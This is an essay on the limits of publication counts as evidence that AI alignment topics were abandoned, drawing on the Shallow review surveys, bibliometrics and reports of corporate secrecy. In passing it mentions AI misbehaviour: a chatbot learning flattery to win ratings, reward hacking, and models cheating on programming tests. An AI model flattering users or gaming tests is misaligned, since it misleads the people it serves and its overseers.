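# Why a fall in publication counts does not show that an alignment topic was abandoned

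## What publication counts measure and what abandonment means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A small example of the problem is a chatbot that learns to flatter people because flattery earned it high ratings in training. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes testing what models can do and preventing people from misusing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international overview of the field, begins with a chapter on assessing risks. Most alignment research would fit in its second chapter, on building trustworthy systems, which covers work from defining a system's purpose to checking that the system works as specified.

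A topic is a research question and the methods people use to study it, whatever name it goes by. Interpretability, for instance, is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Debate is the attempt to get reliable answers from untrusted AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a judge. A research agenda is a stated programme of work on a topic, usually from one group or organisation. An agenda can end when the organisation that announced it closes, while researchers elsewhere continue to work on the topic.

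Gavin wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of an annual survey, that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. Anyone writing the history of the field will want to know which topics researchers abandoned, and a fall in the number of papers is the most convenient sign. How reliable that sign is depends on how papers are selected for the count.

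Alignment research appears in several places. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject each paper, and often post the same paper earlier on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that have not been through peer review). Companies use arXiv too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an approach for Google DeepMind, was posted there. Much alignment research, especially theory, appears on the Alignment Forum, a curated website, and never goes to a journal or conference. Other work is published on company websites. For example, the second edition of the survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), lists the o1-preview system card, a document OpenAI released with that model, among the outputs of the company's alignment science team.

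### From effort to a number

A publication count is the number of outputs on a topic that a given search finds in a given corpus for a given period. An output is any finished piece of research that someone has made public, whether a paper, a preprint, a report or a forum post. The corpus is the set of documents that the study searches. Between the research and the number lie five stages:

1. Effort. People deliberately spend time and resources on the topic.
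2. Finished work. Some of that effort ends in a result that somebody writes up. Some ends in failed experiments and stalled drafts.
3. Public release. The researchers, or their employers, publish some of the finished work and keep the rest.
4. Entry in a corpus. The database or reading list takes in some of the public outputs. The fraction it takes in is its coverage.
5. Retrieval. The search finds some of the relevant documents in the corpus. The fraction it finds is its recall.

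A loss at any stage lowers the count. In symbols,

N = E × f × p × c × r

where N is the count, E is effort in researcher-years, f is the number of finished pieces per researcher-year, p is the fraction of finished pieces that become public, c is coverage and r is recall.

Suppose researchers spend ten researcher-years on a topic and finish two pieces of work per researcher-year, or 20 in total. If they release 80% of them, 16 become public. A corpus with 75% coverage contains 12 of those, and a search with a recall of two-thirds finds 8. If their employers become more secretive and allow only 40% to be released, the same search finds 4. The count halves even though the researchers did the same amount of work.

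Because the factors multiply, a drop of a tenth in each of the four after E lowers the count by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), although no single drop is large enough to attract much notice.

The formula simplifies how research works. Each stage takes time, so this year's count partly reflects the effort of earlier years. The factor f also changes with the style of work. A team that switches from short theoretical notes to year-long experiments will finish fewer pieces with the same staff. Searches also pick up unrelated documents. The 2025 survey searched arXiv for the word "alignment" and had to filter out papers on sequence indexing.

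The last stage depends on the person searching as well as on the field. The same survey contained about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives two reasons for the jump: "We looked harder and the field has grown." The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which alone would have taken 300 links to about 360. If output grew roughly in step with the field, most of the rise in 2025 came from looking harder. Conversely, compilers with less time the following year would record fewer links, and a reader who saw only the totals could mistake that for a decline in research.

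### What abandonment is

Abandonment is a lasting end to deliberate effort on a topic, with no successor continuing it. The definition concerns effort, the first stage of the chain, so a group that works on a question for three years without publishing has not abandoned it. Publications can also continue after effort ends, since a group that stopped work last spring may still be publishing old results well into next year.

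"Lasting" rules out dormancy, a pause after which work resumes. Researchers may pause while they wait for a grant, a better model to experiment on, or a colleague with the right mathematics. Dormancy and abandonment look the same while they are happening. The difference shows only in whether work later resumes, so any verdict about a topic where publication recently stopped has to be provisional.

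Researchers may also stop working on a question because they have answered it, which is completion. Suppose someone proves that a proposed training scheme cannot work even in principle, and researchers move on. Effort has ended for good and no successor continues it, but it would be odd to say that they abandoned the question. The definition of abandonment should therefore apply only to questions that are still open. Negative results make this harder to judge, because the proof settles whether that scheme works but leaves the wider question it was meant to answer as open as before. Whether researchers abandoned the wider question depends on what they did next.

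Replacement occurs when researchers keep the question but adopt a better method. Since a topic consists of a question and its methods, replacement ends only part of the topic. A historian can correctly write that researchers abandoned the old method, as long as the sentence does not imply that they abandoned the question.

A topic is absorbed when its question or method continues inside work that has another name. Recursive reward modelling, a plan to train AI assistants that help people judge the work of other AI systems, may be an example. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) described it as "supposedly not dead" and as one of the tools that OpenAI would build. "Supposedly" is fair, because an outsider has trouble telling whether a method has really gone into a larger project or whether people have merely said that it will. Absorption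 and replacement can also occur together, when a team changes its method and its vocabulary in the same year.

Abandonment also means different things for a person, a group and a field. A person abandons a topic by stopping for good. A group abandons it when its members stop working on it as a group, even if some of them continue elsewhere. The field abandons it only when everybody has stopped and nobody takes it up again, so the departure of one group, however famous, implies very little about the field. If even one researcher is still working on the topic after fifty others have left, the field has not abandoned it. The historian should instead write that effort declined steeply. That may well be the more interesting claim, and it needs evidence about how much effort remained.

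Imagine a topic with only one researcher, who publishes two papers a year and then takes a year of parental leave. Effort drops to zero and, after a delay, so does the publication count. If the researcher returns to the topic, it was dormant. If the researcher returns to a different topic and nobody else takes up the old one, the researcher and the field abandoned it at the same time, since nobody else was working on it. Nobody can tell from publication counts during the leave which of these is happening, but asking the researcher might quickly settle it.

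Or suppose a team wants to detect when a language model is lying. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and gets poor results for a year. The team then switches to asking the model follow-up questions and looking for contradictions, which works better. The team would disappear from a count of papers on probes, but by the definition of abandonment it has replaced its method and is still working on lie detection.

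The word "deliberate" is harder to apply. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists ontology identification as a topic, which means finding out how an AI system represents the world and how to get it to report what it knows. The review describes much of interpretability as "incidentally aiming at this". Suppose everyone who works on ontology identification by name stopped, while interpretability research continued as before. If some interpretability researchers were still trying to answer the same question, the topic would have been absorbed into interpretability. If their results only happened to bear on it, nobody would be making a deliberate effort, and the field would have abandoned the topic even though it still produced useful results. The two cases differ in what the researchers are trying to do, so a publication count could be the same in both.

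### The two lists in the Shallow review

The annual survey of alignment research already separates a lack of output from a lack of activity. Each recent edition ends with two lists, one of agendas or organisations without public outputs that year and another, called the Graveyard, of those "known to be inactive". The latest edition dates from 17 December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by 5 December 2026, which is unsurprising because the last two came out in the second half of December.

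The compilers call the survey shallow because they are not specialists in most of what it covers and spend little time on each entry, about an hour in 2024 and about two in 2025. Gavin's only criterion for including an agenda in the 2023 edition was that the compiler had heard of it and at least one person had been working on it recently. This criterion tests for effort and uses the same threshold as the definition of field-level abandonment.

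For the next edition, technicalities and colleagues started from the 2023 list and moved out every agenda without public outputs during the year. Agendas they knew to be inactive went to the Graveyard. To find new ones, they searched arXiv and machine-learning conferences, collected every Alignment Forum post, and reviewed the top 100 posts by novelty and by karma, the forum's score from readers' votes. They gave "vibes" as their criterion for including something.

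The 2025 edition was more systematic. According to the *Methodology* page on the survey's website, the compilers collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, every post under "AI" on the discussion site LessWrong, and the links in several newsletters. A language model first sorted the material, and people then went through it by hand. This produced around 70 agendas. For most of the agendas that the compilers moved to the two lists at the end, they also asked people from the agenda whether the survey had missed any outputs or other work.

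That last step shows why the lists need different evidence. The compilers put an agenda on the first list when a search finds nothing, which is a count of zero at the end of the chain. To put an agenda in the Graveyard, they have to know that activity has stopped, which they cannot learn from an empty search.

In 2024 the first list included externalised reasoning oversight, an Anthropic agenda that later returned under another name. The idea was to check the reasoning that a model writes out in words for signs of misbehaviour. Also on the list was Tensor Programs, mathematical work on very large neural networks at the company xAI. The Graveyard was longer. It included:

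- the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024;
- the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had by then turned to policy;
- "old-school OpenAI", with the names of people who had left and of teams that no longer existed;
- the Cambridge laboratory of the researcher David Krueger;
- one strand of work, on interactions between language models, by the Alignment of Complex Systems Group.

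All of these are groups, or a group's part in some topic, rather than questions that the whole field had dropped. The MIRI entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes the note "Some of them continue to work on alignment elsewhere." Krueger's laboratory is listed in the Graveyard under Cambridge, but also among the live entries under Mila, an institute in Montreal, with two outputs for 2024. A count of papers by affiliation with Cambridge would have made it look as if the group had ended, when it had moved.

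Commenters disagreed about the survey's entry for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. The survey's Graveyard listed only "the name" of the team, and a reader objected that, according to press reports, OpenAI had dissolved the team itself and its leaders had left. A contributor to the survey replied that a relevant continuation seemed to be under way in another part of OpenAI, and that the agenda was also "alive in other parts of the community". The reader agreed at once that the agenda was alive elsewhere, but had seen no new work from OpenAI towards the original goal. It remained unclear, even to people who follow the subject closely, whether OpenAI itself had given up the agenda.

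The 2025 edition reworded the first list. Its heading now refers to organisations, and the compilers say they know of no public technical safety output from them, "though they are active otherwise". The list includes Safe Superintelligence Inc., a company that publishes almost nothing. It also includes three entries that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had listed among the agendas with public outputs: the cognitive software programme of the company Conjecture; QACI, a formal proposal for getting an AI system to work out its own objective; and Pr(Ai)2R, a group that studies interpretability through cause and effect. Each of the three went from having listed outputs to having none in a year when the compilers considered the organisation active.

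The survey's 2024 entry for Pr(Ai)2R, headed "Causal Abstractions", named the researcher Atticus Geiger and listed five outputs. In 2025 the survey listed none for the group, but it had a separate entry for causal abstractions, which named Geiger first and listed three outputs. Work on the topic had clearly continued, even though the organisation's count fell to zero. The drop from five outputs to three means little, because the entries are selections and not full bibliographies.

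For Conjecture and QACI, the evidence of continued activity is mainly the compilers' statement that they were "active otherwise", which is ambiguous. It could mean that people were still working on the same agenda and had nothing to show yet, or equally that the organisation was busy with something else and may have abandoned the agenda. The compilers do not explain each case. They use only public information, and in the 2024 edition they added that since every organisation has private information, their picture would be "systematically off by some measure".

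Even the Graveyard is open to revision. One of its 2025 entries is "Science of Evals", the study of how to make tests of AI systems trustworthy. This entry is much closer to a whole topic than anything listed the year before, and the compilers added "but see" and a pointer to further work beside it.

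## The argument from a falling count to abandonment

To get from fewer papers on a topic to the conclusion that researchers abandoned it, a historian needs four premises:

1. The measured fall is real and not noise.
2. The count tracks public output.
3. Public output tracks effort.
4. The fall in effort means abandonment, and not completion, a pause or a merger with other work.

These premises are easy to overlook, as an example from computer vision shows. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted 80,814 papers by topic, drawn from five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. One topic was neural radiance fields, a method of building a three-dimensional scene from photographs. At CVPR, a computer-vision conference, papers on it peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined. Khanbayov and Kurban call the decline "consistent with a partial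 migration of research effort" towards diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A historian who shortened this careful wording to "researchers abandoned neural radiance fields after 2023" would need all four premises.

### What each premise needs

The historian can conclude that the fall is real only if they ran the same search on the same corpus in both periods and the drop is larger than chance would produce. With yearly totals as small as 31, chance alone can produce a noticeable drop.

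The count itself also has to fall, not only the topic's share of the field's papers. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that grew from 50 papers to 200 over those years would have quadrupled, but its share would have halved, from about 2% to 1%.

For the count to track public output, coverage and recall have to stay roughly constant, but they do not have to be high. A search that finds a third of the public outputs in both periods will still measure a 50% fall correctly. Molas-Gallart and Ràfols, who study research evaluation, call an indicator "longitudinally stable" if its relation to the thing it stands for is the same at each date. One of their examples of an indicator that can lack this stability is the number of companies that academics and new graduates start, used as a measure of entrepreneurial attitudes. When youth unemployment rises,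 some graduates start companies because they cannot find jobs.

In the radiance-field example, the corpus contains only main-track papers at five conferences, and the topic labels come from titles and, where available, authors' keywords. A group that began sending its work to a journal, or naming a different method in its titles, would drop out of the count.

Public output tracks effort only if researchers finish about as many pieces per year of work as before and release about the same fraction of them. In *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, Martin (1996) distinguished scientific activity (the people, money and equipment used in research) from scientific production (the results). Martin considered publication counts a reasonable measure of production, but effort is part of activity, so inferring it from a count takes a further step. Counts also reflect the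 publishing habits of employers, countries and research areas, and how much papers matter for promotion and grants. Martin warned against assuming that these influences are small or cancel out over long periods or in large totals.

The number of papers can change without a matching change in research effort, as it did in Australia. In the 1990s the Australian government funded university research by a formula that depended largely on the number of papers. By 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth 800 Australian dollars to the university. Hicks, Wouters and their colleagues report in the Leiden Manifesto (2015), a set of ten principles for using research metrics, that the number of Australian papers rose but that the additional papers appeared in less-cited journals. Presumably, an employer that stops rewarding papers will get fewer of them from the same amount of research.

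In AI safety, secrecy can also lower the count. In *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field by counting its papers, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found few on interruptibility (whether people can safely stop an AI system while it is running) or reward hacking (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted). They suggested that this might be partly because some organisations had decided not to publish.

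The remaining premise, that a fall in effort means abandonment, is false whenever some effort continues. Even if effort did end, the historian still has to rule out that the topic was completed, paused or merged into another. Researchers who worked on radiance fields, for example, may have moved to 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer way of representing scenes that appeared as a topic at CVPR in 2024 and reached about 38 papers in 2025. If so, they were still working on the same question with a different method. Topic counts cannot show whether this happened, but comparing authors' names might.

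### Forty finished pieces

Effort multiplied by the number of pieces finished per researcher-year gives the number of finished pieces, so the formula for the count shortens to

count = finished pieces × fraction released × fraction in the corpus × fraction the search finds

Suppose that researchers finish 40 pieces of work on a topic in each of two periods.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
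| Finished pieces | 40 | 40 |
| Fraction released | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fraction in the corpus | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Fraction the search finds | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Count | about 26 | about 11 |

The count falls by 58% with no change in effort. It would fall to about 19 if only the fraction released changed, to about 22 if only coverage changed, and to about 17 if only recall changed.

A single change can lower all three fractions in the same period. Suppose that many researchers on a topic leave universities for companies. Their new employers hold back more of the work and put some of the rest on company websites, which the database does not index. The researchers also pick up their new colleagues' vocabulary, so the old search terms miss more of what they write. All three fractions fall, even though the number of finished pieces does not.

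A historian who knew the fractions could recover the original 40 finished pieces by dividing the later count by 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.6. But the fractions are estimates, and their uncertainties compound. If each of the three could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the same count is compatible with anything from about 26 to about 66 finished pieces. Finished work might have dropped by a third or risen by two-thirds, so it would be misleading to report a 58% decline in research. The Leiden Manifesto recommends publishing error bars with an indicator where possible, and otherwise at least avoiding false precision.

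### How strong the evidence is

A fall in publication counts can be evidence that a topic was abandoned, even though it doesn't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same fall occurs in topics that researchers have not abandoned. These topics are called live here, even if they are dormant or continue under another name.

Suppose researchers have abandoned 300 of 1,000 topics, so the prior probability of abandonment is 30%. Suppose also that 90% of abandoned topics show a fall of the size in question, while the other 10% do not because old results are still coming out. That gives 270 abandoned topics with a fall. If 45% of the 700 live topics also show such a fall, they add 315, and 270 of the 585 topics with a fall, or about 46%, are abandoned. If only 10% of live topics show such a fall, they add 70, and 270 of the 340 topics with a fall, or about 79%, are abandoned.

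The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With A for abandoned, L for live and F for a fall,

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | L) × P(L)]

The ratio of P(F | A) to P(F | L) measures the strength of the evidence. It is 2 when 45% of live topics show the fall and 9 when 10% do. With the other numbers unchanged, abandonment is more likely than not if fewer than about 39% of live topics show such a fall. A historian could be 90% sure of abandonment only if the figure were about 4%.

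The prior matters as well. A historian who starts at 10% instead of 30% ends at about 18% in the less favourable case and 50% in the more favourable one. A low prior is often reasonable for the claim that a whole field abandoned a topic, because one remaining researcher would make the claim false.

Even when 45% of live topics show a fall, only 30 of the 415 topics without one (about 7%) are abandoned. On these numbers, a steady count is much better evidence that a topic is live than a falling count is that a topic has been abandoned.

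The rates of 45% and 10% are illustrative, and real rates would have to come from topics whose fate is known. Khanbayov and Kurban ran this kind of test for rises in publication counts. Using data up to 2021, they fixed four criteria, including rapid recent growth and papers at three or more of the five conferences. They then applied the criteria to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which topics at least tripled their annual count in 2023–2025. Thirty did, and the criteria had picked out 19 of those, or 63%. But the criteria had also picked out 52 of the 193 topics that did not triple, so only 27% of the flagged topics went on to triple, about twice the rate among all 223.

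A test for falls would be harder to run. The counts show whether a topic tripled, but someone would have to find out by other means which topics researchers had abandoned. For small agendas, at least, there is reason to suspect that counts often fall while work continues. In the 2025 edition of the Shallow review, three entries went from having listed outputs to having none, although the compilers considered the organisations active.

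### The case for counts

Publication counts have considerable practical advantages. They are public, and anyone with the query and the corpus can repeat the search and dispute the result. Khanbayov and Kurban, for example, put their code online. Counts are also easy to produce, which Martin thought was a large part of their appeal. In a sample of 121 empirical papers from the journal *Scientometrics*, Martin found that 60% used publication counts, far more than used any other indicator. Martin argued that people use such indicators "because they are there", often without asking which aspects of research they capture. This ease explains why counts are popular, but it does not make them accurate. It also lets a historian check a hundred topics, whereas interviews would cover only a few.

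Daraio, Glänzel and Gorraiz (2025), in *A Responsible Framework for an Appropriate Bibliometric-Based Research Assessment*, argue that critics should object to the inappropriate use of indicators, not to the indicators themselves. They ask whether an indicator suits a particular purpose, and require it to be valid (to measure what it claims to measure) and reliable (to give stable, reproducible results). Publication counts are often reliable. The dispute about abandonment is mostly about validity, because a search can return the same count every time and still measure effort poorly.

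Researchers also have career reasons to publish, since hiring, promotion and grants depend partly on papers. Someone who spends three years on a topic will usually want to publish something about it. A long gap in a university group's publications is therefore better evidence that work has stopped than the same gap at a company that keeps its research secret.

The main alternative to counting papers is to ask the researchers, but they tend to describe their own work too favorably. A group leader with a pending grant application has little reason to say that the agenda is finished. Outside experts can also be unreliable. Martin judged that peer review had been quite effective at choosing between new areas of research but "far less satisfactory" at identifying declining ones. In interviews with about 120 researchers at British universities, Martin also found that a typical academic was reasonably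 familiar with the work of six to ten departments, almost entirely within their own subfield. An expert who says that nobody works on a topic any more may therefore be right only about the people they know.

Hicks and Wouters accept that metrics can counter bias in peer review but insist that they must not replace expert judgement. Daraio and colleagues also point out that peer review can be arbitrary. These authors were mainly concerned with judging the quality of research, but the same point applies to judging whether a topic is still active. An expert's impression of a topic and a count of its papers tend to be wrong for different reasons, so comparing them can reveal mistakes in either.

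Distortion can also plausibly explain only so much of a fall. If the number of finished pieces stays the same, a 58% fall requires the three fractions to drop to about three-quarters of their earlier values on average, and a 95% fall requires them to drop to a little over a third. In the example above, a 95% fall would take the fraction released from 0.8 to about 0.3, and coverage and recall from 0.9 each to about a third. Changes that large ought to leave traces, such as a new publication policy or a database that stopped indexing a major conference. The exception is a single change that removes nearly every piece from the count at once, as a new name for the topic can.

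Sceptics of counts also need to say what evidence would change their minds, since anyone can always suppose that hidden work exists.

### When the inference succeeds

A familiar slogan says that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, it is false. Let H be the claim that a topic is live and E the event that a search finds new papers on it. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

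The probability that the topic is live, before a search for papers, is a weighted average of its probability if the search finds papers and its probability if the search finds none. So if finding papers would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. How much it falls depends on how likely the search was to find papers if the topic was live.

Palaeontologists once believed that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, because they had found no later fossils of it. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. Fossils form rarely and people find only a few of them, so a gap of more than sixty million years in the fossil record was weaker evidence of extinction than it seemed.

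Publication databases usually miss less than the fossil record does. Suppose a live topic produces five public outputs in a year, and a search finds each one independently with a probability equal to coverage times recall. If coverage and recall are both 0.9, the chance of missing all five is about 1 in 4,000. If coverage is 0.75 and recall is 0.6, it is about 1 in 20. If the search finds only a fifth of public outputs, it will miss all five about a third of the time, so an empty result is weak evidence that the topic was abandoned.

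However, the misses may well not be independent. If the five outputs come from one group that has changed its terminology, the search will probably miss all of them for the same reason. The historian therefore needs to know which kinds of paper the search misses, as well as how many.

*The epistemology of absence-based inference* adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of epistemic coverage, the condition that makes a source's silence informative. Roughly, a source provides such coverage of a subject when, for a high proportion of claims on that subject, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. If a national newspaper doesn't report that the prime minister resigned yesterday, a subscriber can conclude that it didn't happen, but can't conclude the same about a neighbour's resignation.

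The "if" in that condition requires high coverage and recall, so that the search finds new work when it exists. The "only if" requires the search to return few irrelevant papers. Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. At that level, a count of 100 includes about 10 papers on something else. If all research on the topic stopped, a similar number of irrelevant papers might still appear every year, and the count would level off near 10 instead of reaching zero. A historian should read the last few papers before treating them as evidence that research continues.

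The inference from a falling count to abandonment succeeds when the fall lasts for years and reaches near zero in every outlet where people working on the topic publish, and when the searches have high coverage and recall. The fall has to last for years so that delayed papers can appear and researchers who paused can return. It has to reach near zero because a topic that has lost half its papers may still have plenty of people working on it. If the search left out the Alignment Forum or company websites, work that moved there could look abandoned. The historian must also check that the question is still open and that the people who worked on it were free to publish, because the count can also fall to zero when a question has been answered or the work is kept secret.

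Many cases will fall short of this standard. In work on the philosophy of geology, Brewer defends treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a hypothesis to the evidence. A historian of alignment can likewise respond to a falling count by taking abandonment as a working hypothesis and listing what else would have to be true. If researchers abandoned a topic, the people who used to publish on it should now be working on other questions, and their recent papers should not use its methods under another name. Either prediction could turn out to be false, and the historian can test both in about an afternoon by reading those researchers' recent papers.

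## Research that is done but not published

Reading the recent papers of people who used to work on a topic is a good way to check whether they dropped it, but only if their employers let them publish. A group that keeps all its research internal has a publication count of zero, however much it does.

Secrecy can explain a fall in publication counts only if organisations have become more secretive or the work has moved to more secretive organisations. Suppose researchers finish 20 pieces a year on a topic, 15 at universities and 5 at companies. If universities release 80% of their pieces and companies 40%, the public sees 14. If companies later produce 15 and universities 5, the public sees 10, a fall of more than a quarter even though no organisation has changed its policy.

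### Why organisations hold work back

A lot of research probably stays unpublished because writing it up takes time. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes this among the "mundane" reasons for missing papers. Researchers may also have less career incentive to write papers at a company than at a university. One OpenAI employee wrote online that the company rewards people more for changing its products than for writing papers.

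Companies have a commercial reason to withhold even safety research, because the same result can make a system both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A company that found a reliable way to stop its models from cheating on programming tests would have reason to keep the method from competitors.

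Patents don't seem to protect AI companies that publish their research as well as they protect drug companies. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed told *China Science Daily* (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*) that a drug company can publish a finding and still own it, while an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics, gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's large language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but Abdalla said nobody paid Google for it.

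Lawyers and communications staff may also object to a paper. A preliminary measurement of how often a model gives harmful advice could turn up later in a lawsuit, and a frank account of a model's bad behaviour can attract hostile news coverage. Such objections most affect research that finds problems. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said in 2025 that it had become much harder to publish a paper on a problem without also offering a solution.

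Finally, researchers may fear that others will misuse a result. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards helps people who want to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, but think that some work on adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) is safer unpublished. If a company became more worried about misuse, it could therefore publish fewer papers on robustness but as many on interpretability as before. Someone comparing the two counts might wrongly conclude that staff had moved from robustness to interpretability.

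### What is known about each company

The clearest policy change was at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had made its vetting of papers stricter and more bureaucratic. The scientists thought the changes were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The *Financial Times* also reported a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive.

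According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back results in which Google's models did worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research outside the company.

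An embargo lowers a publication count temporarily, but stricter vetting can stop papers from ever appearing, so the count may stay low for as long as the rules last. Suppose a team finishes one paper a month and normally releases it at once. If a six-month embargo begins on 1 April, the team releases papers in January, February and March, then nothing until October. Its total for the year is 6 instead of 12. The next year it releases 12 again, all of them six months old.

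It is unclear how much of DeepMind's alignment research these rules affect. A test that exposes a flaw in one of Google's models could well be alignment research, and the reported rules would discourage its release. But also in 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues published a long account of DeepMind's approach to safety.

By 2026 DeepMind was also losing more of its researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. The evidence for that link is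 thin, and current and former staff who spoke to Nolan blamed better-paid offers elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public.

These departures complicate any count of DeepMind's papers. When people leave, the company's effort on their topics may fall, but some of them presumably continue their research elsewhere. Zeki found that 25% of those who had left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Whether their work shows up in a count depends on the new employer's publication policy.

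The best-known evidence about OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left the company in 2025. In an essay that July, French-Owen wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, but that most of the work "isn't published" and the company should do more to get it out. French-Owen saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI system that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, notes that French-Owen worked there for just over a year, while the staff grew from 1,000 to 3,000. The claim that most of the work is unpublished is therefore one person's impression of a large, quickly changing company, not a measurement.

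People with more direct knowledge disagreed about this. A current OpenAI employee replied that most of the company's research on existential risk (the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) did get published, and that there wasn't much of it. This employee had never met resistance to publishing such work, but a former employee had met it on several projects. The current employee then conceded that their own experience was probably unusual and that the company had probably blocked some papers, based on what people they trusted had told them. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish before OpenAI dissolved it.

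At least two researchers later left OpenAI and said it was too guarded about the research it published, according to a *WIRED* report described in Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. Their criticism concerns the company's general attitude to publication more than any particular alignment topic.

Anthropic seems to have been more open. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025 a senior researcher there said people were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. If that is right, the main obstacle to publishing at Anthropic is the work of writing papers, which is likely to affect small and inconclusive results the most. Both speakers worked for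 Anthropic, so their accounts may be too favourable.

In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described a wider trend of companies withholding research that they might once have shared. None of this evidence shows what fraction of finished work any company releases, because outsiders do not know how much its researchers finish.

In medicine, it is sometimes possible to know how much completed research goes unreported, because many studies appear in a public register before they have results. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* compared the register ClinicalTrials.gov with databases of papers and found that the results of over 80% of the completed studies in its sample had not been disclosed after three years. That figure cannot be applied to alignment, where the work and the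 incentives are different, but it shows that the fraction released can be very low in a field where publication is the normal way to report a result.

### Counting what companies publish

In July 2026, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint in which they measured how little many AI companies publish. They studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that had existed at any time from 1998 to 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, to find papers to which the company had contributed substantially.

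The search found 2,077 publications: 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. 许 reports that more than half of the companies had no publications. The most influential 5%, about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

A large number of companies published no papers, but many of them were presumably building AI systems the whole time, and some must have done research to build them. Others may have done only product engineering, with nothing scientists would think worth publishing. A historian therefore can't tell from a count of zero whether a company did unpublished research.

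The inclusion rule also leaves out much public work. If a doctoral student leads a project and three OpenAI researchers help, the paper doesn't count unless one of the three is its corresponding author. The study did not track blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. Google DeepMind is presumably missing because it belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. The study covers all kinds of AI research and gives no separate figure for alignment.

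When eight people write most of a company's papers, as at OpenAI, a single resignation can remove a topic from its publication record. The remaining colleagues may continue the work but never lead a paper on it.

Delaney and colleagues had earlier counted safety papers by topic. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and arXiv. They assigned each paper to the best fit among 11 categories, which they had drawn up from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness for 10 and tests for dangerous capabilities for 9. The other 11 papers fell into five further categories.

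The remaining two categories, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AI systems, had no papers. Multi-agent safety concerns the risks of interactions between AI systems, and control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Delaney and colleagues described both as nascent approaches that people outside the companies were exploring. A company can have no papers on a topic because it has not started working on it, and a table of totals does not distinguish this from abandonment. The zero for multi-agent safety also depended on how Delaney and colleagues defined the category, since DeepMind had published papers on interactions between AI systems in general.

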